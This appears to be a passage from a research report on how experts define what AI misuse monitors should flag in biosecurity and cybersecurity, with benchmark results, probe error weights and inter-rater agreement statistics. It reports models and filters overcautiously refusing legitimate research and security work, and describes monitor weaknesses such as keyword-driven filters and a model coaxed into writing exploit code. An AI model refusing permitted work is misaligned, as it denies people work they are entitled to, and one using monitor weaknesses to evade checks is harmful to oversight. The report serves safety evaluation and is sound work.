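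Ten of the 24 themes in the Related Biology tier are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, which makes them hard negatives, and the strictest models' wrongful refusals were mostly on these themes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these refusals as errors of judgement at the edge of risk, which a better definition of what models should refuse could probably reduce.

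That may be right, but a better definition isn't the only possible remedy. A developer who thinks missing a dangerous request is much worse than refusing a harmless one will set a low threshold for refusal. Most of the extra false alarms will then fall near the boundary, even if the developer and SecureBio's specialists agree exactly on where it is. Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model misunderstood a request or its developer chose to be cautious.

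A single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts answered by the four models that refused best. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues call it a blind spot, but specialists at several companies might instead have considered the theme and decided that it was safe enough to discuss. Marshall and colleagues anonymised the theme for safety, so outside biologists can't judge which explanation is more plausible.

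The researchers also retested four of the models on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the restricted tiers had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had before. Its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. This suggests that a developer can add a monitor that catches far more of the dangerous requests with little effect on ordinary users, at least for single questions from people who aren't trying to evade it.

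At least one developer, Reflection AI, has used BioTIER to test a new model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that Beam, which anyone can download, refused 64.6% of the prompts in the restricted tiers, the second-highest share among 13 open models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. But Beam refused 67.3% of the middle tier and only 62.9% of the most dangerous one. The difference is small, but a model that had learned the specialists' ranking should have refused more of the most dangerous tier.

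### Routine research and concealed hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can recognise danger in realistic research work, where the request itself may not reveal the danger. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks and 46 red-team tasks. The routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. The red-team tasks are fictional, and the specialists hid the hazard in an attached file, such as a sequence or dataset, so an agent has to analyse the file to find it.

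The researchers ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused legitimate research more often than concealed hazards.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. These filters are monitors, so the benchmark provides rare external evidence of how deployed monitors affect working biologists.

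Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the wording of a request rather than its biology. They report that the combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. That is weak evidence on its own, because some providers may be stricter about everything. The gap between the two sets is better evidence, because the specialists put alarming words in one and kept them out of the other. But because they chose the wording this way, the gap doesn't show how often filters make such mistakes in everyday use.

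The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it. An agent had to give a reason from a fixed set adapted partly from the Fink Report. To exclude refusals that were right by accident, the researchers counted a refusal only if its reason matched one a human reviewer had assigned. GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks this way, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many tasks that few were left to measure it on.

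Wrongful refusals look rare in BioTIER's results and common in BioSecBench-Refusal's. This is partly because BioTIER consists of single questions, many of them general, while BioSecBench-Refusal consists of practical tasks with data. The two groups of specialists also seem to have set different limits on what models should help with. BioTIER puts detailed help with some legitimate virology in its middle tier, so a model should refuse it to the general public. Wintermute and colleagues treat published work as legitimate and note that refusing to help with it applies a stricter standard than scientific journals do. The same refusal could therefore count as correct on BioTIER and overcautious on BioSecBench-Refusal.

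Wintermute and colleagues accept that a refusal test in biosecurity has no single correct answer, because the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and on who has access to the model. This is again the modelling view of elicitation. The specialists could tell a developer what a task involves and what might go wrong, but someone still had to decide how much risk to accept.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

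The difficulty of laboratory work helps protect the world from biological weapons. Experiments fail for reasons that papers rarely mention, and scientists learn to fix them through practice. The Virology Capabilities Test, which shares several authors with BioTIER, measures how much of this practical knowledge a model has. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

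The July 2026 version has 279 questions, and 107 of them need no images. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer is right only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Reflection AI reports that on the 107 text questions, human experts scored 21.1%, Beam 52%, and the best of the 13 open models 56.4%.

The experts' score looks terrible, but the marking is strict. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly three-quarters of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only

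0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

of the time. So 21.1% is compatible with knowing a good deal. It does suggest that an individual virologist can't reliably judge every reply in virology, and that a model may know more than the specialist who is supposed to define its limits. A developer would want several specialists with different backgrounds for this reason too.

The test shows that virologists can state much more than they usually publish when they have a specific problem to discuss. It can't measure tacit knowledge in the strict sense, because somebody had to put every question and answer into words, and it doesn't show that a model can pass laboratory skill on to a user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks. Access to language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve their success, although it helped a little with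 intermediate steps. Marshall and colleagues add that so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial had limited power to detect a difference. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

If practical skill is the main barrier, the most dangerous help may be advice on why an experiment isn't working. This makes it hard to define a concept for a monitor, because graduate students ask for the same advice every day in similar words. A definition based on alarming topics would miss these questions, but one broad enough to include them would flag much of ordinary biology.

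### Definitions that outsiders can't read

All these projects withhold some of their material from the public. Ackerman and colleagues restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. They thought the categories and elements were general enough to publish, but after a safety review they withheld the details of four of the nine categories. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to developers and verified researchers who request it. Wintermute and colleagues published only two of their 107 tasks.

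Secrecy can also affect the measurements. Reflection AI ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science background spent five hours using a model to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Nemesys Insights, one of the two firms behind the Biothreat project, worked with outside specialists on a 14-item marking scheme. They deliberately left out several key items so that the scheme wouldn't help an attacker. This was a reasonable precaution, but a plan that got only the omitted items right would have scored zero. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero.

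Publishing a full definition of dangerous biology would be reckless, but secrecy makes the definitions harder to check. Most biologists can't look for gaps in them, as outside chemists can with Anthropic's published lists. Outsiders also can't check whether the Biothreat tasks and BioTIER's top tier cover the same material, or whether both omit the same technique. The people with access are a small community and tend to know one another, so if they share a mistaken assumption, few people are in a position to notice. For example, SecureBio's researchers worked on both BioTIER and the Virology Capabilities Test, and Nemesys Insights worked on both the Biothreat benchmark and Beam's trial.

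### Has any of this reached an internal monitor?

None of these projects is publicly known to have supplied the definition or the training data for an internal monitor. The Biothreat benchmark measures what models can do, the Virology Capabilities Test measures what they know, and BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal measure what they refuse. Anthropic has a probe that screens for biological weapons, but it hasn't said who wrote the lists behind its Constitutional Classifiers. Companies may be using the specialists' work privately. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER, which suggests content classifiers as one way to apply its taxonomy.

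A developer who wanted to use BioTIER this way should be careful about training on its prompts. There are only 542, and a model or monitor trained on them can no longer be fairly tested on them, although SecureBio has kept some prompts back to detect this. The harmless prompts are also generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the dangerous ones. A probe could therefore separate many of them by how practical they sound, and it would then flag a student who asks for a detailed but innocent protocol.

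The written themes and categories may be more useful than the prompts. A developer could have a language model generate thousands of examples from them, as Anthropic did with its constitution, then ask specialists to correct the ones near the boundary.

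## How have cybersecurity experts specified what monitors should detect?

A developer who wants to define cyber misuse has much more to start from than one who wants to define dangerous biology. Security analysts deal with real attacks every working day, while biosecurity experts mostly have to imagine them. An analyst who dismisses an alert may learn within hours that it was a break-in, because intruders leave traces in logs and on infected machines. Defenders have also spent decades describing attacks in forms that other organisations can use.

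### Rules for recognising attacks

Much of this knowledge takes the form of short detection rules. Analysts write Snort rules to pick out suspicious network traffic, YARA rules to pick out suspicious files, and Sigma rules to search the logs in which computers record events. Each rule combines conditions that software can check. A toy rule for ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, might be

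contains "your files are locked" AND contains a payment address

An expert who writes a detection rule can run it on a large collection of harmless files, fix the false alarms, and publish it for other teams to refine. Experts therefore write these definitions themselves and use examples to correct them, without a knowledge engineer. GAVEL applies a similar idea to a model's activations.

But the toy rule would also flag a police leaflet that reproduces a ransom note. Similarly, a break-in by criminals can leave the same traces as one by testers the company hired. A security team can tolerate these false alarms because an analyst can look at the alert and phone the testers. A misuse monitor has to judge a request for help before anything has happened, usually without knowing who has permission, so a developer can't simply load the existing rules into it.

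Analysts also share a vocabulary, ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It groups attackers' techniques by tactic, or the goal they serve, such as "Discovery" (learning about a network). A developer could use ATT&CK to make sure that two specialists mean the same thing by a label, provided both apply it the same way.

### How consistently do people apply ATT&CK?

Researchers usually test this by having two people label the same written accounts of attacks. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), two annotators labelled reports on the hacking group APT29. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.70.

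The annotators disagreed more than that average suggests. On one report, they made 22 and 19 annotations, but only 11 were in common, and only eight of those had matching labels. Between them, they had marked 30 different things (22 + 19 − 11) and fully agreed on eight. The published agreement for this comparison is 0.67, which is fairly close to eight out of 11 (0.73). This suggests that it leaves out the 19 things only one person marked. Those 19 matter to a developer because a monitor trained on one annotator's labels would learn to ignore what only the other had noticed.

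Agreement also varies between concepts. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two researchers labelled sentences from 83 incident summaries, choosing from 211 techniques. Their agreement averaged 0.68 across 114 techniques and was below their standard of 0.7 for 49 of them.

Checking existing labels doesn't seem to be much easier. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether 147 attack steps had the right ATT&CK label. Their agreement was 0.67 on a statistic that gives partial credit for near agreement. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a higher figure, 0.76. Its researchers looked for common causes of disagreement and covered each one in their labelling guideline, much as Berlin and Swanda did when models disagreed about a policy. The studies use different statistics,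 so small differences between their figures may mean nothing.

In some datasets, a second person labelled only a few of the documents. One expert labelled all of *AnnoCTR* (2024), and another person labelled nine documents as a check. In those nine, one of them marked 10 mentions of industry sectors and the other marked 20, with about seven in common. The researchers expect more training would have raised the agreement.

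The vocabulary also keeps changing. *ThreatPilot* (2024) reports that MITRE had modified 81.5% of the techniques since 2022 and several descriptions now differ significantly from earlier versions. The researchers had to add new labels to old reports. A probe trained on the old labels would still reflect the old meanings until someone retrained it.

Agreement of about 0.7 is respectable with so many labels to choose from. But most of these annotators were researchers describing past attacks, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether working analysts would agree on which requests a model should refuse.

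### What analysts notice but don't write down

Detection rules and ATT&CK contain only what somebody has managed to state. In *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness*, D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues (2005) started from analysts' actual work, interviewing and observing 41 analysts in seven organisations in the US Defense Department and industry. They produced workflows and tables of the analysts' goals, decisions, required knowledge and obstacles. A knowledge engineer can use such tables to identify which decisions to ask about, but the tables don't specify which cases are harmful and which are harmless.

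Cho, Happa and Creese (2020), in *Capturing Tacit Knowledge in Security Operation Centers*, interviewed ten analysts from six British organisations. Their interviews centred on incidents, as in the critical decision method, but the incidents were hypothetical. In the first, a grocery retailer's platform had become inaccessible. Two analysts who said they would check the logs added that this differed from what they should do, and so did three who said they would block some of the traffic. If the interviewers had asked only for the correct procedure, they would have recorded one that these analysts don't follow.

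In another scenario, a power plant had a sudden rise in alerts about access to its control system, and an employee's laptop kept restarting and was found to contain malware (malicious software). The analysts split evenly on whether these signs belonged to a single event, but all said they would act immediately after confirming the malware. A developer who asked them to label whether each sign was part of an attack would therefore have got contradictory answers, even though the analysts agreed on what to do. The sample is small, and the answers were predictions about hypothetical events.

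Some researchers have worked alongside analysts to learn more from them. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, a US project placed people trained in both cybersecurity and anthropology in security operations centres because many of the skills there were "uncodified and undocumented". The project aimed to make this knowledge explicit enough to automate some of the work. Cho and colleagues describe another team that worked partly inside a centre for over 15 months, which helped it earn the analysts' trust. They also report that some people oppose writing such knowledge down in case it reveals confidential information to competitors.

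Another approach is to record what analysts do as they sort through data. *Studying Analysts' Data Triage Operations in Cyber Defense* presents a system that finds recordings of senior analysts working on events similar to those a junior analyst has identified. This avoids relying on the senior analysts' explanations. However, a recording may show that an analyst opened a log and moved on, but not what they looked for or why they were satisfied.

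All this work concerns people who defend networks. They know what an incoming attack looks like, but they would need to know more than that to predict what an attacker would ask a language model.

### The Gemini probes

The clearest public example of specialists' judgement informing an internal monitor is Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, published in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose cybersecurity partly because harmful prompts closely resemble common defensive requests and somewhat resemble coding requests, which are even more common.

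Cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled two sets of short prompts, one of attack requests and one of hard negatives. The hard negatives included requests to review code for vulnerabilities and questions from learners on security-training platforms. The researchers added ordinary prompts, mostly from user traffic and Gemini's training data, and a few longer conversations. The training set had only 3,175 prompts. The published breakdown doesn't count the hard negatives separately, so it's unclear how many the specialists supplied.

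The probe the researchers chose for further experiments scores every run of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Within each run, it weights tokens by learned importance. As with Anthropic's probe, the specialists only had to label whole prompts.

The researchers compared the probe with two Gemini models that read the text and followed a written detection prompt. They also trained the probe's design under an earlier setting that gave less weight to missed attacks:

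| | Selected probe | Same design, earlier setting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% | 16.01% |

The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as Flash but flagged fewer than half as many hard negatives. This suggests that the probe learned something about near misses from the specialists' examples that Flash's written prompt didn't convey. The researchers tried eight other prompts for Flash, and none reduced both false alarms on ordinary traffic and missed attacks. But specialists had also labelled the test prompts, so the probe may have benefited from learning their labelling habits.

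With the same written prompt, Pro missed nearly twice as many attacks as Flash and flagged about half as many hard negatives. A written definition doesn't by itself determine what a monitor flags, because models apply it differently.

The false-positive rate on hard negatives is reported to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that. Nearly all the percentages published for this test are multiples of 1/149, so the test set probably had 149 prompts, of which the selected probe flagged ten. With so few prompts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 12%. The test set of ordinary prompts was much larger, but even its 0.7% false-positive rate is a problem at high volume, because a million ordinary prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms.

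The researchers therefore recommend using the probe with a language model. When they sent Flash the roughly 8% of prompts for which the probe's scores were least certain, the overall error was lower than with either system alone, although the error bars are wide. They say their findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini, but they don't say whether the selected probe is in use.

### What the error weights decide

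The specialists' labels didn't determine how cautious the probe should be. For that, the researchers combined its errors into one number:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The researchers gave a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing an attack and 2 to flagging a hard negative, so one extra percentage point of flagged ordinary prompts counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of flagged hard negatives. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and because they almost never want to flag an ordinary user but can accept flagging a hard negative now and then.

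Suppose that one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks, while a lower one flags 1.5% and misses 6%. Counting only these two kinds of error, the results are

(50 × 0.5 + 5 × 12) / 55 ≈ 1.5%

(50 × 1.5 + 5 × 6) / 55 ≈ 1.9%

The researchers' method would choose the first threshold, although it misses twice as many attacks.

The weights apply to error rates, not to people, so a weight of 2 does not mean that security professionals are unimportant. If hard negatives make up 1% of harmless traffic, wrongly flagging one counts about four times as much as wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt. It counts less only if they make up more than about 4%.

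The weight of 2 may not have affected the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold on a separate validation set, and their list of datasets shows no hard negatives in that set. If it had none, the weight affected only the ranking of the finished monitors.

Raising the weight for missed attacks from 1 to 5 roughly halved the share of short attacks missed and more than tripled the share of hard negatives flagged, as the table shows. The researchers also used the weighted error to choose among 100 training runs, so the two versions may differ in more than their thresholds. Both versions used the same specialists' labels of which prompts were attacks, so the researchers' choice of weights largely determined how many security professionals the monitor would obstruct to catch those attacks.

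### Could the labels be wrong?

Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the monitors' poor results, but still think the monitors could improve a lot. They don't estimate how many labels are wrong. If 5% of the prompts labelled as attacks were harmless, a perfect monitor would appear to miss 5% of attacks. The selected probe's 8.58% miss rate could therefore come mostly from its own mistakes or mostly from the specialists' labelling errors.

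One of the paper's example attack prompts asks how to carry out a well-known kind of database attack. A student on a training platform could easily type the same question, and the hard negatives include questions from such students. The specialists must have had some way of telling attack prompts from students' questions, perhaps by looking for signs that the user was taking a course or for an explicit request for instructions.

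The paper includes no labelling instructions, and it doesn't report how many specialists took part, how they settled disagreements or how often they agreed. Readers can see that expert judgement improved a monitor, but they can't tell how the experts reached their judgements, so another company couldn't repeat the process from the paper alone.

### Where developers draw the line

Developers' policies state the intended boundary more openly. According to C# Corner's *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibited creating malware and compromising networks but supported looking for vulnerabilities with permission. A monitor usually can't check whether a user has that permission.

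In 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* sorted activities by how people typically use them, separating those "almost always used maliciously" from those with legitimate defensive uses. A specialist can judge an activity's typical use without knowing anything about the person requesting it.

After the company restored access to its Fable 5 model in July 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed version with four categories:

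| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's monitors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
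| Benign use | Secure coding, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic puts an activity in the first category if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. The company admits that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading security software. For the second category, it says legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It describes the monitors as smaller AI systems but doesn't say whether they read text or activations, and it doesn't name the specialists who drew up the lists.

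Many terms in the lists come from the shared vocabulary. The prohibited category includes the ATT&CK tactics of defence evasion, command and control, and exfiltration (taking data out of a network), and the high-risk category includes the tactics of privilege escalation, lateral movement and persistence. ATT&CK doesn't rank tactics by how often defenders use them, so Anthropic had to add that judgement.

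Inconsistent labels may do less harm at this level of detail. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) found that a third of the errors in automated ATT&CK labelling came from confusing similar techniques. In about 79% of those cases, both techniques belonged to the same tactic, so the mistake would often not change a request's Anthropic category.

Part of the definition depends on what other AI systems can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but allow it to find the rest. Its draft scale for rating ways around the safeguards also depends on what existing tools can do. On that scale, helping someone discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A specialist's label for such a request can therefore become wrong even if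 the request and the specialist's standards don't change.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic deliberately sets its monitors to block some requests that fall outside the definition of harmful. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra coverage a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that fewer harmful requests would get through.

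A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it is to separate the definition from the margin. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government then imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes that security teams often use such demonstrations, called proofs of concept, to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work.

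Anthropic also regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work, and found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new monitor that blocks the reported method over 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the monitor would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic thus widened what it blocks, even though it and at least one outside specialist considered the behaviour safe.

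### Checking who is asking

Anthropic and OpenAI now let security professionals prove who they are to get fewer refusals. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April the company added a model that refuses legitimate security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities.

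Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and writing exploits. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each, and they must provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every level prohibits certain activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent.

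The three levels serve the same purpose in cybersecurity as BioTIER's middle tier does in biology. But someone has to define a different boundary for the monitor to use at each level. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have allowed work blocked.

### Complaints about blocked work

Security researchers began complaining as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said it rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including "reading a blog post", according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, another veteran researcher, said the model treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work. AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails* reports that he thought the filter relied largely on keywords, but found such problems understandable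 at this early stage.

Anthropic's own list classifies secure coding and news about cyber activity as benign. So these two researchers and the company probably agree that such requests are benign, and the problem is the monitor or its safety margin. Better elicitation wouldn't fix that. The same applies to the objection in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) that restrictive models hamper security teams during an incident, because Anthropic also lists incident response as benign.

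Other complaints are about the definition. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. An apparent flaw may be unreachable in practice, and a team also needs to attack its own system to check that a repair works. On this view, writing an exploit is an ordinary part of defence, but Anthropic blocks it for unverified users. The article also reports that even verified researchers can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, and that some teams have switched to open models they run themselves.

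These accounts give specific cases of monitors blocking legitimate work, but they come from people with a reason to complain and don't show how often this happens. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a security specialist describes asking Claude for interesting patterns in the new settings of a common programming tool. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request, and the company approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied.

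Anthropic asks verified users to report such cases. In an email to one of them, Anthropic (2026) says that its team reviews each block and uses the feedback to refine the safeguards. This resembles ripple-down rules because working specialists correct the monitor's decisions on real requests, but Anthropic doesn't say in the email whether the specialists have to explain what makes their case different.

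The corrections are one-sided, however, because an attacker who gets help has no reason to report it. If Anthropic relied only on these reports, its monitors would tend to become more permissive. To find what the monitors miss, Anthropic also runs a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways they have found to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

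## How can a definition and its detector be checked?

A developer receives complaints from users and reports from hackers only once a monitor is running. Before that, the developer can test whether experts who apply the definition separately give the same labels, and then whether the detector matches the experts' labels on new cases. It makes sense to test the definition first, because a detector's accuracy is measured against experts' labels and means little if another expert would have labelled the same cases differently.

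### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two experts apply a definition to the same 100 prompts and each flags 30 as dangerous:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A doesn't flag | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 prompts, but some of that agreement could be luck. Two people who each flagged 30% of prompts at random would both flag 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3) and both pass 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58% by chance.

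Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe Cohen's kappa as the most common measure of agreement between two raters. It corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these experts' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

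Now suppose that dangerous prompts are rarer, and each expert flags only three:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A doesn't flag | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Raw agreement has risen to 96%, but chance agreement is now 0.03² + 0.97², or 94.2%, so kappa is only about 0.31. Someone who flagged nothing would agree with either expert on 97 prompts, more than the 96 on which the experts agree with each other. Raw agreement is therefore almost useless for checking the definition of a rare danger.

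Raters can agree on almost every case and still have a kappa near zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item, their raw agreement was 97% but their multi-rater kappa was 0.027. On several others, all the raters always gave the same answer, which leaves kappa undefined because chance agreement is also 100%. Kappa would probably also be undefined for two biosecurity experts who labelled a small sample of ordinary traffic, since neither would find anything to flag.

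### Is kappa too harsh on rare dangers?

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and some attribute it to a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that kappa assumes raters are always guessing. Experts who pass 95 harmless prompts probably recognised that the prompts were harmless, but kappa's correction for chance discounts their agreement as if they had guessed.

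Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different measure, the B-statistic, which is less sensitive to how rare a category is. It is 0.69 for the first table and 0.96 for the second. The second value would wrongly reassure a developer, because the experts in that table agreed on only one of the five prompts that either flagged.

An older suggestion is more useful here, which is to report agreement on the two kinds of verdict separately. For dangerous prompts,

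agreement = 2 × (prompts both flag) / (A's flags + B's flags)

Agreement on dangerous prompts is 0.67 in the first table and 0.33 in the second, compared with 0.86 and 0.98 for harmless prompts. The experts in the second table agree about what is harmless but mostly disagree about what is dangerous, and the low kappa correctly reflects that disagreement. When a category is very rare, kappa is close to the agreement figure for that category alone.

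All these numbers are unreliable because they rest on so few flags. Kappa would have been 0.66 if the two experts had agreed on two of their three flags, and −0.03 if they had agreed on none. A developer therefore needs a test set with many more dangerous and nearly dangerous prompts than real traffic contains.

But raising the share of harmful prompts in the test set also changes kappa. If each expert catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, kappa is 0.81 when half the prompts are harmful but 0.14 when 1% are, even though the experts are equally accurate in both cases. Kappas from different test sets can therefore be compared only if harmful prompts are about equally common in each. For definitions with several categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises also calculating kappa for each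 category, since a good average can hide poor agreement on one of them.

Shankar and Bangdiwala also distinguish reliability, which is agreement between raters, from validity, which is agreement with a known standard. Kappa between two experts measures only reliability, so a mistake they share won't lower it.

### Reaching a consensus

If experts disagree, the developer can have them discuss the definition, but in a meeting the most senior or most talkative person may decide the outcome. The Delphi method is a way to avoid this. As *Consensus criteria for the diagnosis of scabies* describes, panellists first answer open-ended questions anonymously. In later rounds, each receives a summary of the whole panel's answers and can revise their own. The method is fairly cheap and can include people in many countries. Doctors have used it to define diagnoses where scientific evidence was lacking.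 BioTIER's reviewers also had to reach consensus on every prompt, though not necessarily by this method.

Researchers running a Delphi study have to decide what counts as consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined it as a percentage of panellists who agree, usually 70%, 75% or 80%. If 15 of 20 biologists consider a request dangerous, the panel has reached consensus at the 70% and 75% thresholds but not at 80%. The scabies paper lists such arbitrary cut-offs among the method's disadvantages.

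A single agreement percentage also doesn't show how strongly the minority objects. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of the panel to agree and less than 10% to disagree strongly. If 17 of 20 people agreed and three strongly disagreed, the statement would fail. The second threshold seems a sensible safeguard for a definition of misuse, because the three objectors may be the only panellists who have worked with the relevant technique.

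### Keeping the disagreement

A more basic objection is that Delphi rounds can produce artificial agreement. *Identification of Response Options to Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining* reports that social and psychological pressure is still a major reason panellists change their opinions, even though the method was meant to prevent this. *Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis* acknowledges that showing people the panel's ratings may have encouraged conformity, but adds that a tendency towards agreement is part of the method's design.

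That reply is fair if the goal is a rule that everyone can follow, but less convincing if the goal is to find out where the danger is. A panel that moves from 60% to 85% agreement may have learned something from its dissenters, or the dissenters may have grown tired of arguing, and the percentages would be the same in both cases.

Some researchers have therefore changed the method to record disagreement. *Exploring areas of consensus and conflict around values underpinning public involvement* let panellists explain their views and looked for areas of conflict as well as consensus. In *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, statements with at least 85% agreement counted as consensus, and those with 70% to 85% went to another round. The researchers reported the statements that never reached consensus as areas where clinicians differ.

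Probe developers sometimes discard unclear cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did with texts that got middling scores. Some machine-learning researchers propose keeping every person's label instead. If six of ten experts flag a prompt, the developer trains the probe on a label of 0.6 rather than 1. The developer can also send such prompts to a human reviewer, or use them to find gaps in the definition.

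The drawback is that 0.6 can mean several things. All ten experts may be unsure, or six may be certain that the prompt is dangerous and four certain that it isn't. They may have read a sentence in the definition differently or accept different levels of risk, and better wording would fix only the first problem. One of them may have clicked the wrong button. A developer can tell these cases apart only from the experts' reasons, which are imperfect evidence. Still, a developer who keeps the votes, and not just the majority verdict, can investigate them later.

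### Asking the same expert twice

An expert can also disagree with herself. Many of McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants changed their answers when asked again a month later whether a stroke is a disease or a pumpkin is a fruit. The developer can test for this by giving the expert the same prompts in a different order, after enough time for her to forget her answers, and comparing the two sessions as if they came from two raters.

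The result shows how well a detector could possibly do. Suppose that in each session she departs from her usual verdict on a share e of the prompts, at random. Her two sessions agree on a prompt if she departs from it both times or neither time:

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If she agrees with herself on 85% of near misses, e is about 8%. A detector that always gave her usual verdict would then match only about 92% of her labels from either session. A developer who didn't know this might keep trying to improve a detector that had already reached that limit.

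People waver on borderline cases rather than at random, so a retest also shows which prompts to discuss with the expert. Some of her new verdicts may be improvements. Kulesza and colleagues found that people's idea of a concept changes as they label, so if she now rejects a request that she passed a month ago, she may have noticed a danger that the written definition should mention.

### Could the probe have memorised the answers?

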